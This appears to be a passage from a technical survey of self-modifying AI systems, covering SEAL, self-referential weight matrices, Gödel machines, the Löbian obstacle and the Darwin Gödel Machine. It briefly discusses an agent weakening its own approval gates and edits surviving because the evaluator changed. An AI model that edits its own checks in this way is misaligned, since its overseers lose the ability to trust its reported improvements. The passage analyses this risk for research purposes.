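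4. After several attempts on many passages, the outer loop trains the original model to produce more self-edits like those that scored well.

Step 2 is θ′ = Train(θ, e), where θ is the weights and e is a self-edit that the model wrote. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edit went beyond supplying data and gave the model control over some of its own training pipeline. The model chose from a menu how to generate extra training examples, what learning rate to use, how many passes to make over the data and which parts of the text should count towards the error.

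Absorbing the facts in a passage is ordinary learning. Step 4 is more interesting because SEAL's improver is the model that writes the self-edits, and how it writes them is stored in θ. Training θ therefore changes the improver without anyone editing code. The usual division between weights and design works well for a coding agent with a frozen model, but not when the weights contain the procedure for producing the next update. SEAL still can't replace gradient descent with another learning rule, add a layer to its network or write its own test questions.

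**The self-referential weight matrix** lets a system change more of its learning rule. Schmidhuber proposed the idea in the early 1990s, and Irie and colleagues built a practical version in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022). Most networks' weights stay fixed after training, but this matrix, W, computes and applies a change to itself with every input.

When input xₜ arrives, the current matrix produces four things at once:

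(yₜ, kₜ, qₜ, βₜ) = Wₜ₋₁ φ(xₜ)

The output yₜ goes on to the rest of the network. The key kₜ says where in the matrix to make a change, the query qₜ says where to find the new content, and βₜ says how strong the change should be. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive ones that sum to one. The matrix then looks up what it currently returns for the key and for the query:

v̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(kₜ) and vₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(qₜ)

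Finally it moves the first value towards the second:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ) (vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

The function σ maps βₜ to a number between zero and one, and ⊗ spreads the correction over the columns of the matrix that the key selects. Suppose the key selects exactly one column, the value there is 2, the query returns 5 and the strength is 0.5. The stored value becomes 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 3.5. The same matrix also produces the keys, queries and strengths, so the edit can change where and how strongly the matrix edits itself at the next input.

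People still fixed the form of that last equation. The matrix determines its inputs but can't replace it with a different equation. Gradient descent also sets the starting matrix W₀ before the network goes into use, and each new sequence of inputs normally begins from W₀ again, which erases the changes the network made to itself. On the five axes this looks like a deep, algorithmic change, because the network alters how it updates. On the robot ladder it would be L0, because nothing lasts beyond the run. If self-modification is defined as a lasting change, the matrix qualifies only if someone saves the altered version and starts the next run from it.

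### Permitted depth and used depth

The table lists each system's permitted depth, which is the set of parts its rules allow it to edit. A system may be allowed to edit everything and still change only its prompts. Its used depth is the set of parts it does edit, counting only changes that last and affect how it works.

An agent's freedom to rewrite a learning rule is not evidence that it has done so. A set-up called autoresearch gives a coding agent one file that trains a model and lets the agent change anything in it, including the network's layout and the optimiser, the program that applies the learning rule. The model in the file is not the one that the agent runs on. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design learning algorithms, reports a comparison with classical search methods in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over hyperparameters. They did worse than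 CMA-ES and TPE, two standard algorithms that tune numerical settings by trying values and concentrating on the promising ones. Each run lasted only five minutes, which may have favoured small adjustments over new designs.

According to its published record, the Darwin Gödel Machine made more use of its freedom. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* lists its main structural changes. The agent began to view selected lines instead of whole files, replace exact strings instead of rewriting a file, detect empty patches and try again, summarise its history when it reached its context limit, and generate several patches and rank them. These changes affect its tools and workflow, which are most of what it was free to edit. The same paper proposes a useful scale for such evidence, on which a new retry count or sampling setting is weak evidence of redesign and a new way of editing files is stronger, because it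 changes how the agent deals with its tasks.

Zhang and colleagues describe how agents in DGM-Hyperagents progressed within single runs. When predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, early agents received instructions to adopt a "rigorous" persona, while later ones worked through several stages with checklists and explicit decision rules. Other agents built a store of facts about a robot simulator, and some improvers gained a lasting memory and a way to track performance. These changes go well beyond wording, but some of the early rise in scores came from a very shallow repair. The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so learning to format them correctly brought a large gain.

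Researchers can use edit logs to replace such descriptions with counts. Zhang and colleagues log every prompt, tool call, output, code diff, failure and score, and have released the logs, so other researchers could do the counting in four steps.

1. Before the run, list the system's parts and assign every file and function to one of them.
2. For each new version, compare its code with its parent's and record which parts changed.
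3. Check that the changed code runs. An agent may write a memory module and never call it.
4. Undo the change, run the system again and see whether its behaviour differs.

Suppose an agent with permission to edit everything makes 40 lasting changes. Of these, 34 reword prompts, five alter tools and one rewrites the improver. The improver belongs to the used depth only if the new code runs and affects later edits. If undoing the rewrite makes no difference, the used depth covers only prompts and tools. Publishing the number of changes to each part, as well as the list of parts changed, would show that few of the changes were to tools.

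Step 1 needs care because the type of file is a poor guide to what an edit does. Prompts often sit inside program files, so a change of wording can look like a change of code. Conversely, a new prompt sentence telling the agent to run all tests twice before answering can look like a change of wording, but it changes the agent's control flow. Sorting edits by function avoids both mistakes. For training code, *AI4AI-Bench* offers a suitable distinction between changes to how the run is executed and changes to how the model learns. Making the same calculation run faster on a chip changes the execution, while a new objective or update rule changes the learning.

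The log also has to include failed versions, to distinguish an agent that often attempts deep changes and breaks from one that never attempts them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a new agent only if it can still edit code, and on SWE-bench 51.3% of the agents it generated could. A log of the survivors would leave out nearly half of the agents, and probably a larger share of the attempts to change the editing tools, since mistakes there are especially likely to leave an agent unable to edit code. If the evaluator or the improver can change too, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends tracking those changes as part of the system's configuration. Otherwise an edit may appear to survive on its merits when it survived because the scoring changed.

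Used depth depends on the length of the run, the base model and what the tests reward, so it can grow when any of these changes. An agent that changed only its prompts in 80 rounds might rewrite its improver if given a stronger model or a harder task. Permitted depth is therefore the right measure of what an agent could do if left running, while used depth is right for checking claims about what it has already done.

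## How far from its starting design a system can get

A system's reach is the set of designs it can arrive at under its own rules for accepting changes. A list of the parts it can edit doesn't measure reach, because it leaves out how far each part can change. Suppose one coding agent can edit only its prompts but can write them at any length. Another can edit its prompts, tools, improver and training settings, but only by choosing one of three ready-made options for each. The second agent has more depth, but it can only become one of 3⁴ = 81 designs. The first has no such limit, though all its designs share the same tools and model.

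### What a system can write and what it reaches

Descriptions of self-editing agents often mention that the agent can write any Python program. Python programs can in principle carry out any computation, but the claim is true of almost every agent that can edit a Python file, even one that has never made a useful edit.

How far an agent gets from its starting design depends on which changes it proposes, which it keeps and how many attempts it gets. A language model tends to propose code that resembles code it has seen, and the rule for keeping changes can exclude designs that the agent could easily write. Suppose a coding agent resolves 40% of its test tasks. Adding a memory store alone would lower that to 37%, and adding a new search tool alone would lower it to 38%, but adding both would raise it to 50%. If the agent makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never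 reach 50%. An agent that can write the same programs but keeps weaker versions in an archive and builds on them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can reach it.

### The reachable envelope

Wang and colleagues, who sort self-modification along five axes, also give reach a formal treatment. Their learner picks a prediction rule from a hypothesis class, which is the set of rules that its current design can express. An edit to the design may replace that class with a larger or smaller one. The policy-reachable envelope is the union of all the classes that the learner can arrive at:

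𝒢(u) = ⋃ H′, over every class H′ reachable under u

Here u is the learner's utility, the score it uses to decide whether to accept an edit. The envelope is a set of prediction rules and reach is a set of designs, so a new design doesn't enlarge the envelope if it expresses the same rules as a design already in reach. A learner could switch between training algorithms forever without enlarging its envelope, because each algorithm searches the same class of rules.

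Wang and colleagues measure the size of the envelope by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. They prove that the learner keeps its guarantee of being able to learn if and only if the envelope's VC dimension stays below some finite number K. The guarantee is distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, which means that for any error tolerance and confidence level, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

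The proof applies standard results to the envelope as a whole. If the envelope's VC dimension is at most K, then with m examples the measured error of every rule in it is within a margin of order √(K/m) of the true error. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples, the rules in the envelope can label some larger set of points in every possible way. The labels already seen then place no limit on the rest, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

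The learner that sorts points on a line by the sign of a polynomial shows how this works. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times. It can therefore label any d + 1 points in every way, but it can't label d + 2 points alternately positive and negative, so the VC dimension is d + 1. With 1,000 examples, and leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, the margin is:

- at degree 9, √(10/1,000) = 0.1
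- at degree 249, √(250/1,000) = 0.5

If the measured error were 5%, the true error could be about 15% at degree 9. At degree 249 it could be about 55%, which is worse than guessing. Reducing the margin at degree 249 to 0.1, the same as at degree 9, would take 25,000 examples.

Each increase in degree can look justified, because higher-degree polynomials can do everything lower-degree ones can, so the best fit to the examples never gets worse. At degree 999, the learner can fit 1,000 distinct points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A learner whose utility measured only fit to those points would then stop, because no further edit could raise it. Wang and colleagues' proof that growth can continue forever therefore uses a utility that also rewards capacity. They add that other utilities can also cross the boundary if nothing caps the growth.

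The cap has to apply to the union, because limiting each class separately isn't enough. A class with a single rule has VC dimension zero, but if a learner can move between all such classes, its envelope contains every possible rule.

### The Two-Gate rule

To keep the envelope bounded, Wang and colleagues propose that a learner accept an edit only if it passes two gates. The capacity gate requires the new class to lie inside a reference family chosen in advance, with VC dimension at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples. The validation gate requires the error on separate validation examples to fall by enough:

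new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

ε is the margin by which a measured validation error may differ from the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the old design's measured error is 0.20. The new design's measured error must then be 0.15 or lower for the edit to be accepted. In the worst case, the old design's true error was 0.18 and the new one's is 0.17, so the edit improves the true error by 0.01. With high probability, all accepted edits at once improve the true error by at least τ.

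The rule also limits the number of edits. If the true error starts at 0.20 and the best rule in the reference family has an error of 0.10, the learner can accept at most ten edits that each lower the error by 0.01.

These gates require a lot of validation data. The margin ε is of order √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples, so even with a cap of K = 10, reducing ε to 0.02 takes about 25,000 examples. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, ε would be about 0.14, and the rule would accept an edit only if the agent improved by more than 28 percentage points.

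### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove their results under conditions that a working agent could easily break:

- The examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If an agent chooses its own tasks, or the tasks change as it works, the proof needs other statistical tools.
- Nobody tunes the reference family, the cap or the thresholds on the validation examples. A learner can reuse the same examples for many edits if these are fixed beforehand. Otherwise it needs fresh examples or a method designed for safe reuse.
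- Only one kind of change happens at a time. When an agent edits its tools, memory and learning rule together, the cap must cover everything that the combined edits can reach, since changes that are harmless separately may have no bound together.
- The gates stay in place. An agent that can edit its own approval rule may gain utility by weakening it. Protecting the rule with another rule raises the same problem again, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved it.

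A system that loses the guarantee can still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case bounds predict, but they argue that a system that keeps enlarging its options can't rely on this continuing.

On real hardware, the envelope is always bounded. Labelling k points in every way takes 2ᵏ different rules, so a system with at most 2ᴺ possible designs, each fixing one rule, has a VC dimension of at most N. A scaffold limited to 200,000 characters of eight bits each has at most 2^1,600,000 forms. If its base model is frozen and always gives the same answer to the same input, the envelope's VC dimension is at most 1.6 million. That bound satisfies the theorem but is too large to give useful assurance to someone with a few hundred test tasks. In practice, the envelope's size relative to the amount of data matters more than whether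 it is finite.

### A ceiling for systems with frozen weights

A different limit applies to the quality of the designs a system can reach. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider a system (W, C) with frozen weights W and a scaffold C that it can rewrite. They start from the fact that gains on a bounded score must eventually shrink. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and a system starts at 0.30, its total gain can't exceed 0.70, so gains of 0.01 per round could last for at most 70 rounds.

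They then assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of edits the system can reach. They also assume that each set of weights W has a best achievable quality, V*(W), which no scaffold the model can construct will exceed. Under these assumptions, the system levels off at or below V*(W) and can exceed it only if the weights or the architecture change.

Most of the conclusion follows from the second assumption. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that nobody has measured either assumption. V*(W) may also be far above anything the model can do unaided, because a scaffold can contain programs with abilities the model lacks. The AI in Conitzer's trial trained a new language model in response to a single prompt. An agent could add such a model to its scaffold without changing its own weights, so V*(W) would have to account for that possibility.

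Below the ceiling, a scaffold change can end a plateau. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent held up by a test that passes and fails unpredictably. The agent writes a script that isolates the fault, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then check repairs it couldn't check before, so it can get further with the same model.

The scaffold can raise the ceiling itself only if it can change the model's weights. SEAL does this by training on material it has written, and other methods do it by training the model on the task at hand during use. The frozen-weights argument does not apply to these systems, but they are still limited because new weight updates can interfere with old ones. SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined for this reason as its self-edits accumulated.

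Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also claim that choosing the best answer from several agents can't exceed the best single agent's ceiling, by which they mean the highest quality that an agent reaches on any task. This doesn't limit benchmark scores, which are averages over many tasks. If one agent solves only the first 50 of 100 tasks and another solves only the rest, choosing the better answer each time solves all 100.

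Their experiments test the ceiling only indirectly. They gave a coding agent, run with each of two Claude models, four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. The average gain from each round after the first fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 with the weaker model, and from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 with the stronger one. But solved tasks had no room to improve, and the agent was revising its answers, not its scaffold. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code changed also declined from one commit (saved change) to the next. The same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so a fixed limit on how far a system can get from its starting design isn't needed to explain it.

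They propose, but did not run, a better test that would keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold. One version of the agent would have no tools, the next could run tests, the next could also search code, and the last could write tools and keep them. Each would attempt the same tasks many times. It would be evidence of greater reach if the richer scaffolds solved tasks that the simpler ones never solved in any attempt, but not if they only solved the same tasks sooner.

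### Neural architecture search

The longest record of machines redesigning networks comes from neural architecture search. Interest grew after 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose layouts for others. People defined the search space, the set of layouts the program could choose from. In many later studies, the program designed only a small block from a short list of operations, and the researchers decided how to stack the blocks into a network.

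A well-chosen search space can account for much of a system's score. If every layout in a space scores between 93% and 95% on an image test, a search can improve on the worst layout by at most two points, and the people who designed the space deserve credit for the other 93.

In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared leading search methods with random sampling on one language task and one image task. Random search that stopped unpromising runs early did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method. A version in which the sampled layouts shared one set of weights did better still, and set a new best result for architecture search on the language task. Designers can therefore credit a search method with a result only if the method beats random choice within the same space.

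AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, left less of the search space for people to design. It began with empty programs and evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the standard method of training them. These are far from an empty program, but people had already used them for decades. The researchers had also divided each program into three functions, for setup, prediction and learning, and they ran the experiments on small tasks.

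### Architectures proposed by language models

Language models can propose a new network design directly as code, without having to choose from a fixed set of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, which uses language models to propose, program, test and analyse designs for linear attention. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses a fixed-size memory, so the computation grows only in proportion to length.

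ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters (weights). These produced 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention network. The search tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 achieved what Xu and colleagues call state-of-the-art results under their own test conditions. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the best of the five and for three human designs.

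| Architecture | Designed by | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | People | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | People | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-ARCH | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, nearly three times Mamba2's improvement of 0.34. It gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.25 on new ones. The size of this drop suggests that some of the improvement came from overfitting, although Xu and colleagues take the positive average gain on the new benchmarks as confirmation that it did not. Differences of this size may also be partly due to chance or the test conditions, since Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points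 below the original here.

The comparison doesn't control for computing resources either. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, but the five finalists processed it 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and had 42% to 99% higher peak memory use. An engineer with a fixed budget could have trained DeltaNet on more text instead.

ASI-ARCH could write almost any layer in code, but it mostly recombined known ideas and moved only a moderate distance from its starting library. That library held about 150 entries from some 100 papers on linear attention. Xu and colleagues had a language model judge where the ideas in each design came from. It attributed 51.7% to the library, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was only 6.6%. These designs relied heavily on gates, which control how much of a signal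 passes through, and on convolutions, which combine neighbouring items. Xu and colleagues consider this reliance sensible in such a specialised field, and it may well be.

The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues present this as a sign that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But a count of designs that beat a fixed baseline can grow indefinitely through small variations on one good idea, so it doesn't measure progress or how far the designs moved from the starting point. Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, over 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. This result favors ASI-ARCH over OpenEvolve, but it doesn't show how ASI-ARCH would compare with random changes to the same code, the kind of test that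 Li and Talwalkar applied to earlier searches.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, and reports that its best architecture has the same nearly threefold advantage over Mamba2. It uses the same baseline and starting library as ASI-ARCH, so the result is only weak independent confirmation.

A more recent search uses far fewer experiments and a fairer comparison. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents a total of 80 research rounds. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but each had a written profile of a different scientific field, such as dynamical systems or streaming algorithms. The agents searched at 150 million parameters, starting from Gated DeltaNet-2, a strong human design. Slower designs received less training text to keep total computation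 equal, and the rules excluded any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. The best design adds a second, simpler memory to the one in Gated DeltaNet-2. Liu and colleagues report that at 1.3 billion parameters it beat the baseline in every category they tested.

Control runs by Liu and colleagues are good evidence that the changes a system is permitted to make don't determine how far it gets from its starting design. When they removed the scientific profiles, the search levelled off early, even though the model, the tools and the permitted changes were the same. Giving each agent an equal number of turns, instead of favouring those whose recent ideas had worked, also led to weaker designs within the same budget. People still set the limits, since the agents could change the memory and how the network updates and reads it, but not the network's depth,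 width or feedforward layers.

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) allowed broader changes and started from a much weaker design. Their system, HADA, redesigns programs that use a small neural network to steer a numerical search. One agent edits the program's entire code, including the neural network and its training, and a second edits both agents' instructions. Over 100 steps, HADA turned a deliberately naive template into programs that, according to Yu and colleagues, outperform leading human designs on three types of problem. The weakness of the template partly explains how far HADA moved from it.

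These systems show how far AI can change a network's design. None of them runs on the networks it designs, so they don't show how far any system has changed its own architecture.

### Measuring the distance between designs

Researchers need a measure of distance between two designs to say how far a system has moved from its starting design. They could count the lines of code that changed, compare the two computation graphs, or compare behaviour. A computation graph shows each operation as a point and each flow of data as an arrow. The distance between two graphs is the number of points and arrows that researchers would have to add, remove or relabel to turn one into the other. A simple behavioural distance is the share of test tasks on which the two designs get different results.

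The three measures can disagree completely, as these invented examples show.

| Change | Lines edited | Change in computation graph | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable throughout a scaffold | 400 | None | None |
| Raise a network's learning rate a hundredfold | 1 | None in the network | Large, if training fails |
| Merge two linear layers that have nothing between them | 5 | Two operations become one | None, if the merged weights are exact |
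| Add a recovery routine for a rare crash | 60 | A new branch | None on tests without a crash |

Line counts are easy to compute but mostly reflect the coding style of the person or model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues refined them into a survivor ratio, which divides the size of the net change in lines by the total number added and deleted. A session that adds 100 lines and one that deletes 100 lines of unused code both score 1. The ratio averaged about 0.55 for both of the Claude models they compared, so it didn't distinguish the stronger model from the weaker one.

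Graph distance ignores names and formatting, but the measured distance depends on how much detail the graph includes. If a whole call to a language model is one node, a new prompt can transform the agent's approach without changing the graph. Adding another copy of an existing layer looks like a huge redesign if every multiplication is a node.

Comparing behaviour comes closest to measuring what users care about, but the result depends on the tasks. Two agents that each resolve 30 of 100 bugs have the same score, yet if they resolve entirely different bugs, they differ on 60 tasks. Randomness also adds to the difference. If two runs of the same agent differ on 12 tasks, a difference of 15 between the old and new agents is weak evidence of change. Researchers need to run the original design twice and report that difference too.

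ASI-ARCH uses another measure to reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. It compares the written motivations behind the designs, and a language model then judges whether the new design is substantially different. This is fast, but two motivations can differ even when the code does nearly the same thing.

Distance from the starting point can also exaggerate originality, because a system that starts from an empty program can end up far from it with a textbook method, as AutoML-Zero did. Measuring the distance to the nearest existing design corrects for this, and the distance between two human designs is a reference for judging whether the result is large. For ASI-ARCH, researchers could compare each of the 105 designs' distance from DeltaNet with the distance between DeltaNet and Mamba2. Xu and colleagues have released the code for all 105, so others could make this comparison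 without repeating the search.

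## Judging whether a change is an improvement

A system can move far from its starting design without working any better, so it needs some way to decide which changes to keep. EURISKO relied on Lenat for much of this judgment, and Ren and colleagues argue that modern agents still need their own reliable way to judge changes. A system can try to prove in advance that a change will help, or it can make the change and test the result. A proof would be conclusive if its assumptions were true, but nobody has made this method work for a realistic agent. Testing is practical, but noisy scores and unfair comparisons can make a useless change look like an improvement.

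### Proof: the Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the design of the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial software combines an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm that steers a robot, with a program that searches for proofs. A rewrite goes through five steps.

1. **The designers write the axioms.** These are formal statements that the machine takes as true. They describe its hardware, the rewards and costs of its actions, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's own initial code, and its goal. Including the code isn't circular, as the quine shows.
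2. **The goal becomes a utility function.** Utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until its lifetime ends at time T:

   u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

   Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. Searching for proofs uses up lifetime, so the function includes its cost.
3. **The proof searcher proposes a rewrite.** It tries out small programs, each of which writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software and builds a proof about it. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording part of the machine's present state, so they can't insert an invalid line.
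4. **The searcher looks for the switch theorem.** This theorem states that switching at some time t₁, slightly in the future, is worth more than not switching:

   u(switch at t₁) > u(keep the present software at t₁)
5. **The machine switches.** The new program takes over and may overwrite anything in the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal", in a limited sense. Keeping the present software includes continuing to search, so the switch theorem compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine can expect a reward of 100 if it never changes, 105 if it makes a certain rewrite now, and 120 if it waits for a better one. It can't prove the switch theorem for the available rewrite, even though that rewrite improves on the original, because 105 is less than 120. Schmidhuber's result assumes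 that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, in which case the machine can validly prove the switch theorem for a harmful rewrite.

Some rewrites are improvements but can't be proved to be. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time to search for proofs would have to ignore some improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about those cases either. But people can still try out a change without proving that it helps.

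The time needed to find a proof is a more immediate problem. The searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to a prior probability. With ten instructions to choose from, that probability falls tenfold with each extra instruction, so a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. If the program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the factor of 10²⁰ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, as he points out, but it would still have to find the first proof with the slow one.

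Short proofs exist for simple cases. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with a long set-up phase, which earns nothing, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A few axioms are enough to prove that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. A proof for a coding agent would need axioms that predict how a language model with billions of weights will respond to a new tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, because a testing tool that suits an agent in one configuration may confuse it in another.

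### The Löbian obstacle

Proving that a change is an improvement is harder when the successor also relies on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as "tiling" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The original agent then needs some assurance that all of these successors will keep its goal.

Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor B that thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same system. A can't check B's actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A hasn't foreseen. B may also be far more intelligent than A, as in the case Fallenstein and Soares consider in *Vingean Reflection*. A therefore needs to prove the general statement that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

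Write □X for "T proves X". A needs T to prove □X → X for every statement X about safety. Löb's theorem rules this out:

If T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that the theorem holds for any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If T could prove that all its own proofs about safety reach true conclusions, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

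The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. It starts from a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X", written L ↔ (□L → X), and assumes that T proves □X → X.

1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → X, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L.
3. Together these give a proof of X. So □L → □X, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
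4. Combining □L → □X with the assumption □X → X gives □L → X.
5. That is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and by checking that proof it also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → X, T proves X.

The assumptions about T in this argument are hard to give up. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief include the same assumptions and become inconsistent if they allow self-referring sentences like L. Many models of rational agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on those logics.

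The obstacle also seems to affect the Gödel machine. If a rewrite makes the machine press a lever forever, the rewrite's value follows from the axioms about levers and rewards. If the rewrite keeps a proof searcher, its value depends on which later rewrites that searcher will approve, so the machine needs grounds for relying on those approvals. A proof of the switch theorem covers all later self-modifications, which Schmidhuber considers a strength, but this also makes the theorem harder to prove.

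There are several partial answers. A can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If A uses T plus an axiom stating that T's proofs are sound, it can approve a B that uses only T. B can then approve only a successor that uses a system weaker than T, so each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two earlier constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The same paper suggests letting a successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the logic, offering two systems of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

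Another approach is to prove only that stated properties of a system still hold after it changes itself. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifications carry such proofs. For a coding agent, one property might be that no tool ever deletes a user's files. That is much easier to prove than the soundness of all the agent's future reasoning, but it doesn't show that a new tool makes the agent better at its work.

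### Testing: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Löb's theorem limits what A can prove about B, but A can still run B and see how well it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with coding agents, using benchmark scores in place of proofs. Zhang and colleagues start it with an archive of one agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats a loop:

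1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Choose a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of the parent's failures and describes one improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change to a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. **Evaluate.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents attempts another 140.
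5. **Archive.** The system keeps every child that can still edit code and discards the rest.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on a weight w:

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

Here α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is its number of working children. An agent's probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, an agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.10. An agent that scores 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. An agent that scores 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.05, so it still has a small chance of being chosen.

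Working children enter the archive regardless of their scores. The system uses the scores later to choose parents, and the researchers use them to pick the best agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked to be solvable, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. They also ran three controls, each changing one part of the system. The table gives the best agent's score in percent.

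| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, so only the latest agent can be a parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The final agent nearly matched OpenHands, a leading human-designed open-source agent, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit could cripple all later versions, and the search barely improved on its starting point.

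The evidence for the other differences is weaker. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Those three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's ten-point lead over the control in which the original agent makes every edit is large compared with that variation, but how much the control's score varies between runs is unknown. Spending also differed. On SWE-bench, the control without the archive and the control with the original editor each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, although all three ran for 80 rounds. Some of the extra cost probably came from testing, because more of the full system's agents could edit code and so went on to the longer tests.

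SWE-bench Verified is also less trusted than it was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). An OpenAI audit earlier that year examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These faults affect the original agent as well as its descendants, so they are unlikely to explain a 30-point rise by themselves, but they make it harder to tell how much of the rise reflects better programming.

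### How a useless change can look like an improvement

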